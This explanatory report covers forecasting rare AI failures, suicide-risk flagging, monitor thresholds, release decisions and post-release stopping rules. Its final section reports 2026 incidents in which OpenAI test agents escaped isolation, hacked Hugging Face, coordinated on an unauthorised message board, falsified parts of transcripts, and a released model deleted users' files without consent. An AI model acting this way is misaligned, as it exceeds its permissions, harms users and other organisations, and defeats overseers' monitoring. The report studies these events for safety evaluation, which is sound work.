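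Suppose one prompt in 50,000 belongs to such a group, perhaps messages that express thoughts of self-harm in a private code, and the model fails on half of them. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of including none from the group. The evaluator would then draw the same line as in the worked example and forecast a worst-prompt risk of 1.7% for 100,000 prompts. But a deployment of that size has an 86% chance of including at least one prompt from the group, in which case the true worst-prompt risk would be at least 50%. The chance of at least one failure during the deployment would be 68% instead of 12%.

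Despite the bias towards caution, some forecasts on real user messages were too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open models on 85,601 messages from WildChat that the dataset's moderation labels marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with a word from a list of offensive terms. With 44 test prompts, the median forecast for every model was too low at some deployment sizes, and at each model's worst size it was between 5 and 246 times too low. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

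Forty-four prompts is a very small test, but a larger one does not reliably fix the problem. In a related analysis, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the probability that a reply would begin with a harmful word in deployments ten times as large as the test. The forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't assume that a wrong forecast will overstate the risk.

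### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecasts more accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment. They fit the line to the ten riskiest test prompts and calculate its error on the riskiest deployment prompts. They then adjust the model to reduce the square of that error.

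The forecasts are usually too high, so a model can become more predictable if its true risk rises closer to the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum found that training often raised the true risk in this way, so their main method blocks any part of an update that would directly raise a prompt's risk.

They tested the idea in two small settings. In the first, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a one-word password secret. Each password had 935 prompts, including three attacks that a computer search had optimised against the model. A random test of 44 prompts therefore had an 87% chance of including none of the attacks. Training reduced the squared error of the forecasts about 60-fold and also made the worst leaks practically impossible.

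In the second setting, a program had to cross an eight-by-eight grid while avoiding traps, which appeared in about one layout in 650. The new method reduced the squared error about 14-fold. Training the program directly to do better on the same layouts reduced it by about as much, but the new method had a lower error when the researchers also applied a simple correction to the forecasts.

The evidence for larger models and natural prompts is much weaker. In the password game, a model with 8 billion parameters improved only 1.4-fold. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained models on real WildChat messages, the forecasts improved in all 12 runs, but the models had broken down. The models they checked gave no usable reply to any of 16 ordinary prompts, and most replies consisted of asterisks. The researchers do not count these runs as evidence for the method. A version of the method that keeps the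 model close to its original behaviour reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on WildChat, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

The remedy also requires examples of the rare mode. The final password tests used new passwords but the same kinds of attack as the training. If developers don't know that a group of dangerous prompts exists, they can't include it in the training, and the forecast may still miss it.

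### When users do not resemble the test

The forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of prompts between test and deployment, not their content. Angell and colleagues also forecast worst-prompt risk, using 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests. They put a random 30% in the test and accurately predicted the chance that the rest, which served as the deployment, would include a prompt above a given risk. These conditions were favourable because the random split almost certainly put versions of the same requests on both sides, and the deployment was little more than twice the size of the test.

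Evaluators can easily allow for some changes in users' behaviour. If each of 10,000 people tries 25 unrelated prompts, the evaluator should forecast for 250,000 prompts instead of 10,000, which raises the worst-prompt risk in the worked example from 0.2% to 3.1%. If risky prompts become 100 times as common at every level of risk, the forecast changes as if the deployment were 100 times larger, and the forecast risk for the worst of 10,000 prompts rises to 6.5%.

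Adaptive attackers are harder to allow for because they learn from the model's replies. They keep the wording that came closest to working, change it and try again, so their later prompts may be ones that the original sample would almost never contain. The risk then no longer depends only on the number of attempts, so adjusting that number cannot correct the forecast. A better test would sample complete attacks by skilled people or programs and count each attack as one unit, but the result would apply only to attackers of similar skill.

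New uses cause the same problem without hostile intent, because old conversations contain no examples of them. Parulekar and Liu warn that a model may also have learned a goal that matches its developers' intentions in training but not in unfamiliar situations. This mismatch could make rare catastrophic failures much more common. Changes in traffic already affected OpenAI's replay forecasts, even though these covered behaviour far more ordinary than catastrophic failures.

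An evaluator can check part of the assumption before release by fitting the line to prompts from one period or group of users and using it to forecast the worst prompts from another. If a line fitted to last spring's users fails to forecast last autumn's, forecasts for next year's users are unlikely to hold. Success would be weaker evidence that they will hold, because both groups used older models. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probabilities during deployment so the developer can update the line as users' prompts change.

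## Deciding on release and checking afterwards

A forecast or flag is useful only if someone acts on it, and how high a flag's positive predictive value (PPV) must be depends on the action.

### What a flag has to justify

The economic analysis of US primary care mentioned in the first section is *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021). They simulated a health system that assesses everyone a model flags and then offers one of two treatments. A treatment counted as cost-effective if it cost at most $150,000 for each extra year of life in full health.

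| | Safety plan and phone calls | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Health care cost per person | $96 | $1,088 |
| Assumed cut in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| PPV needed for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |

Doctors already act on similar risks elsewhere in medicine. US guidelines recommend blood thinners for people with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke passes 0.6% to 2%.

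The PPV needed depends on the treatment and the harm, and hardly at all on how common suicide is. When Ross and colleagues halved or doubled the population's risk, the PPV for deaths needed to justify therapy stayed at about 0.15%. But a model has to be better to reach that PPV when suicide is rarer. The sensitivity needed rose to 72% when the risk was halved and fell to 18% when it was doubled.

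The required PPV also depends on how well the treatment works. If the phone calls worked half as well, the PPV needed for attempts would double to 1.6%, and if they didn't work at all, no PPV would be high enough. Most of the evidence for both treatments comes from people who had sought emergency care, often after an attempt. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend pilot studies and consider large-scale use premature.

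A low-cost response can also do harm. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports a trial that compared two such programmes, delivered mostly by online message, with usual care among 18,882 outpatients who had frequent suicidal thoughts. Outreach by care managers did not significantly change the risk of self-harm. Brief skills training raised it by 29%, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 64%. A developer who adds a help message to a chatbot should therefore test whether the message helps.

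### Net benefit for a message and a lock

*Decision curve analysis* (2006) introduced net benefit, the score applied earlier to Pokorny's patients. It counts the true flags and subtracts p / (1 − p) for each false one, where p is the lowest risk at which the response is worthwhile. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) illustrate how p is set with a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. Its benefit equals its harm for patients with a 10% risk of heart attack, because 10% of 10% is 1%, so p is 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, p would be 5%.

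Suppose a monitor reads the conversations of a million chatbot users in a week, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are in crisis. It flags 80% of them and 1% of everyone else. That gives 1,200 true flags and 9,985 false ones, for a PPV of 11%. A flag could trigger a message with crisis resources or lock the account until a person has reviewed it. A lock might end a dangerous conversation, but it might cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to. Suppose the message is worthwhile if the risk is at least 0.1%, and the lock only if it is at least 50%.

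The table gives the net benefit per million users. It includes a stricter setting that flags 30% of users in crisis and 0.01% of the rest, with a PPV of 82%.

| Policy | Message (p = 0.1%) | Lock (p = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Act on nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Act on flags, first setting | 1,190 | −8,785 |
| Act on flags, strict setting | 450 | 350 |
| Act on everybody | 501 | −997,000 |

The first setting is the best choice for the message, but for the lock it is much worse than having no monitor. The developer could use both settings, one for each response. The two columns can't be compared, because helping someone with a message is worth a different amount than helping them with a lock.

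The results depend on p, which is a judgement, so Vickers and colleagues recommend calculating net benefit over a range of reasonable values. If a lock were worthwhile only at a risk of 90% or more, each false lock would cancel nine correct ones. Even the strict setting would then have a net benefit of about −449, so the developer should not use automatic locks.

### Protecting everyone instead

Because prediction models miss more than half of the people who later harm themselves or die by suicide, Spittal and colleagues recommend three things for every patient treated in hospital for self-harm. Clinicians should assess and respond to the patient's needs, treat the risk factors that can change, and provide aftercare that has been shown to work. Nielssen and colleagues argue for an adequate standard of care for all mental health patients.

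The main argument against universal care is its cost. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, a model with 25% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags about 5% of people. Offering therapy to everyone would prevent about four times as many suicides as offering it only to those flagged, but would cost about 20 times as much. Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite another economic model, in which the OxMIS tool saved money and slightly improved health in England by directing more intensive care to patients with a risk above 1%. However, they know of no trial testing whether any suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes.

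The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Spittal and colleagues want to give therapy to everyone treated in hospital for self-harm, not to the whole population. This group is already at high risk, since about 2% of them die by suicide within a year.

The AI equivalent of universal care is a safeguard that covers every conversation or task. For example, a developer could prevent an agent from deleting any data without approval, or train a chatbot to respond with care to any hint of distress. Such safeguards can protect people a monitor would miss, including those who express distress indirectly.

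But a universal safeguard has drawbacks for everyone. If it spoiled one harmless reply in 1,000, a service with a billion replies a day would spoil a million of them. People who constantly receive approval requests may also start approving them unread.

By the net benefit rule, a response should extend to unflagged people if their remaining risk is above p. In the example, the first setting misses 300 people in crisis among about 989,000 unflagged users, a risk of 0.03%. This is below the 0.1% threshold, so only flagged users should see the message. If the message were unobtrusive enough to be worthwhile at a risk of 0.02%, everyone should see it. Effective protections that impose little burden should therefore usually cover everyone, while burdensome ones need a flag with a high PPV.

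### Combining the evidence for a release

Suppose a company will accept at most ten serious harms a year from its chatbot's replies to people in crisis. As in the earlier example, it expects 62 million user-weeks of crisis a year and assumes that one failure in 1,000 leads to serious harm. Its evaluators simulate 20,000 such user-weeks and find no failures. The table adds what they know about the test one step at a time.

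| Evidence included | Upper bound on the failure rate | Serious harms a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 clean trials | 1 in 6,700 | 9 |
| The grader catches only 80% of failures | 1 in 5,300 | 12 |
| The trials are 2,000 templates with ten variations each (ρ = 0.1) | 1 in 2,800 | 22 |
| One failure in 100 leads to harm, instead of one in 1,000 | 1 in 2,800 | 221 |

An evaluator who looked only at the first row would approve the release. The third row uses the design effect, which can make the limit too high, but the beta-binomial limit is still about 16 harms. These figures are upper limits, and the true number could be close to zero.

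The evaluators could also forecast the failure rate. Suppose importance sampling gives a rate of 1 in 50,000, or about one serious harm a year. Such estimates can be ten times too low when the less safe variant rarely shows some kinds of failure. If the true rate were ten times the forecast, the chatbot would cause 12 serious harms a year, and a test with this grader and these templates would still have about a 19% chance of finding no failures. The forecast makes it more plausible that the chatbot is within the limit, but the clean test is too small to confirm it.

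The test cannot show that this chatbot will stay within the limit, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is unsafe either. About 44,000 trials of the same kind without a failure would bring the third row down to ten harms. But no number of simulated conversations can show how often a failure leads to harm, or whether the simulated users resemble real people in crisis.

### When the test cannot settle it

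The company still has several options.

- **A smaller rollout.** Releasing the chatbot to 1% of users for four weeks would cover about 48,000 user-weeks of crisis. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 2,800, and with one failure in 100 leading to harm, the expected number of serious harms is 0.17. If the grader found no failures, the upper bound would fall to about 1 in 12,800, this time from real users. Those users bear the risk, however, and four weeks may not include the attacks or news events that cause failures later.
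- **Limited permissions.** An agent that can read files but not change them cannot delete them, however often it makes mistakes. This reduces severity without requiring a precise failure rate, but it also rules out some useful work.
- **Added safeguards.** A second classifier that stopped 90% of failures would cut the 22 harms in the third row to about two. The company would have to measure that 90% on failures that get past the existing safeguards, since both may miss the same people.
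- **Delay.** More time helps if the evaluators use it for something specific, such as the 44,000 trials. It also keeps the old model in use. If that model fails once in 1,000 crises, the new one is very likely safer even though it hasn't met the limit.

### Putting numbers on untested hazards

Some hazards are hard to test, such as a chain of failures that spreads through several organisations. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment for these cases. Assessors list the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, then trace how each could lead to harm. They give each path a likelihood band and a severity band, as described earlier, and record the evidence and assumptions behind these ratings. They use test results as evidence for individual steps and combine their assessments of the paths in a report card.

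Suppose assessors are estimating how often an agent would permanently destroy a customer's data. They judge that 1% to 10% of tasks give it access to important data, that it would wrongly try to delete the data in 0.1% to 1% of those, and that backups would fail 1% to 10% of the time. Multiplying these ranges gives a rate between 1 in 10 million tasks and 1 in 10,000, or between one and 1,000 losses a year if the agent performs 10 million tasks. That estimate is precise enough if the company could tolerate 10,000 losses, but if it could tolerate only ten, the assessors would need to narrow the ranges, perhaps by testing the backups.

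There are good reasons to doubt such numbers. Engineers can calculate the reliability of a power grid from the known failure rates of its parts, but Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that AI models do not divide into parts like this. A model may also fail in a way that is missing from the assessors' diagram, and the total would then leave it out. The three steps may not be independent either. Readers can also mistake a guess for a measurement when it is given as a number. Yu and colleagues, for example, estimate a medium-sized platform's yearly liability for harmful outputs at roughly $10,000, but this figure depends on assumptions about how severe the harms are.

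Releasing a system already implies a judgement that its risks are acceptable. The best argument for the method is that written bands let other people see and challenge that judgement. The bands are more useful for ranking hazards and finding missing measurements than for proving that the total risk is below a limit.

### A stopping rule for after release

After release, the developer can count real failures. A stopping rule sets in advance how many failures will trigger a pause. Without one, staff may explain away each failure as it occurs.

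If failures are independent and the expected number in a month is λ (lambda), the chance of exactly k failures follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Suppose the tolerable rate corresponds to two confirmed severe failures a month. The table compares three rules.

| Pause if a month has at least | Chance of a needless pause in a month | The same over a year | Chance of a pause in a month if the rate doubles | If it quadruples |
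|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 failures | 14% | 84% | 57% | 96% |
| 6 failures | 1.7% | 18% | 21% | 81% |
| 8 failures | 0.1% | 1.3% | 5% | 55% |

No threshold detects a doubling quickly without also causing many needless pauses. As with a monitor, the right choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a pause only means returning to the previous model for a few days, a threshold of four may be sensible.

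For the worst failures, one case may be enough to justify a pause. If the tolerable rate were one failure in 20 months, the chance of seeing any in a given month would be only 4.9%, so the developer should pause after the first.

The expected count must include only the failures the developer will find. If monitoring and user complaints reveal half of them, a system failing at the tolerable rate produces one confirmed failure a month instead of two. A threshold of four then causes needless pauses about as often as a threshold of six does when two are expected. The expected count must also rise with the number of users. The rule should state who can order a pause and what must happen before the service resumes.

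A stopping rule covers only failures that someone has defined. To find others, OpenAI has AI models review millions of conversations for signs that a user's mood is getting worse. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for model behaviour. This can help reviewers notice new problems, but a factor of two is far too small to pick out very rare failures.

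### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests at OpenAI escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into some of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model used only inside the company. The tests ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products have. An evaluation just before release would have come too late, because the harm happened during testing.

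AINews reports that OpenAI's monitor had earlier reviewed tens of millions of internal coding-agent runs over about five months without raising an alert at the highest level. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. If the monitor missed nothing in 10 million runs, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3 in 10 million on the rate of events that warrant the highest alert. But that bound applies only to runs like those the monitor reviewed. The July agents were working on 898 extremely difficult hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

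More specific warnings had come before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage. The security team fixed the flaws it knew about and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the messages. The attack began within days. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. After a security alert on July 19, OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on July 20.

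A rule to pause all such runs after any unexplained internet access would have stopped them in May. But that rule is easy to choose in hindsight, and its value also depends on how many harmless runs it would have stopped. OpenAI later found that rule-breaking and unauthorised communication had become more common during the model's training, but by then it had used what the investigation revealed to improve its monitor. The monitor available at the time might have missed the trend.

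OpenAI invited outside investigators from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents recruited and directed each other, so these were not 700 independent failures, but counting them as one would hide how readily agents joined.

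The investigation describes one incident in detail but does not estimate how common such incidents are. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in at OpenAI. The investigators spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, so a grader that assumes transcripts are accurate could miss failures of this kind. According to The Decoder, METR says outside researchers would need to run classifiers over the training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred.

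Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a little-used German website, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such cases. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe its first batch of reports, from September, in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose those two until months after they happened.

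In at least one case, the developer knew of the risk before it harmed users. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, reports that the released model GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and databases without consent, although OpenAI had warned about potential risks. The company needed to decide what to do about those risks, such as limiting the model's permission to delete files, and a more sensitive test would not have solved that problem.

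Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. As long as disclosure is voluntary, the number of published incidents is only a minimum for the number that occurred. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from it unless companies report how many agent runs they examined and how likely their monitoring was to catch a failure.
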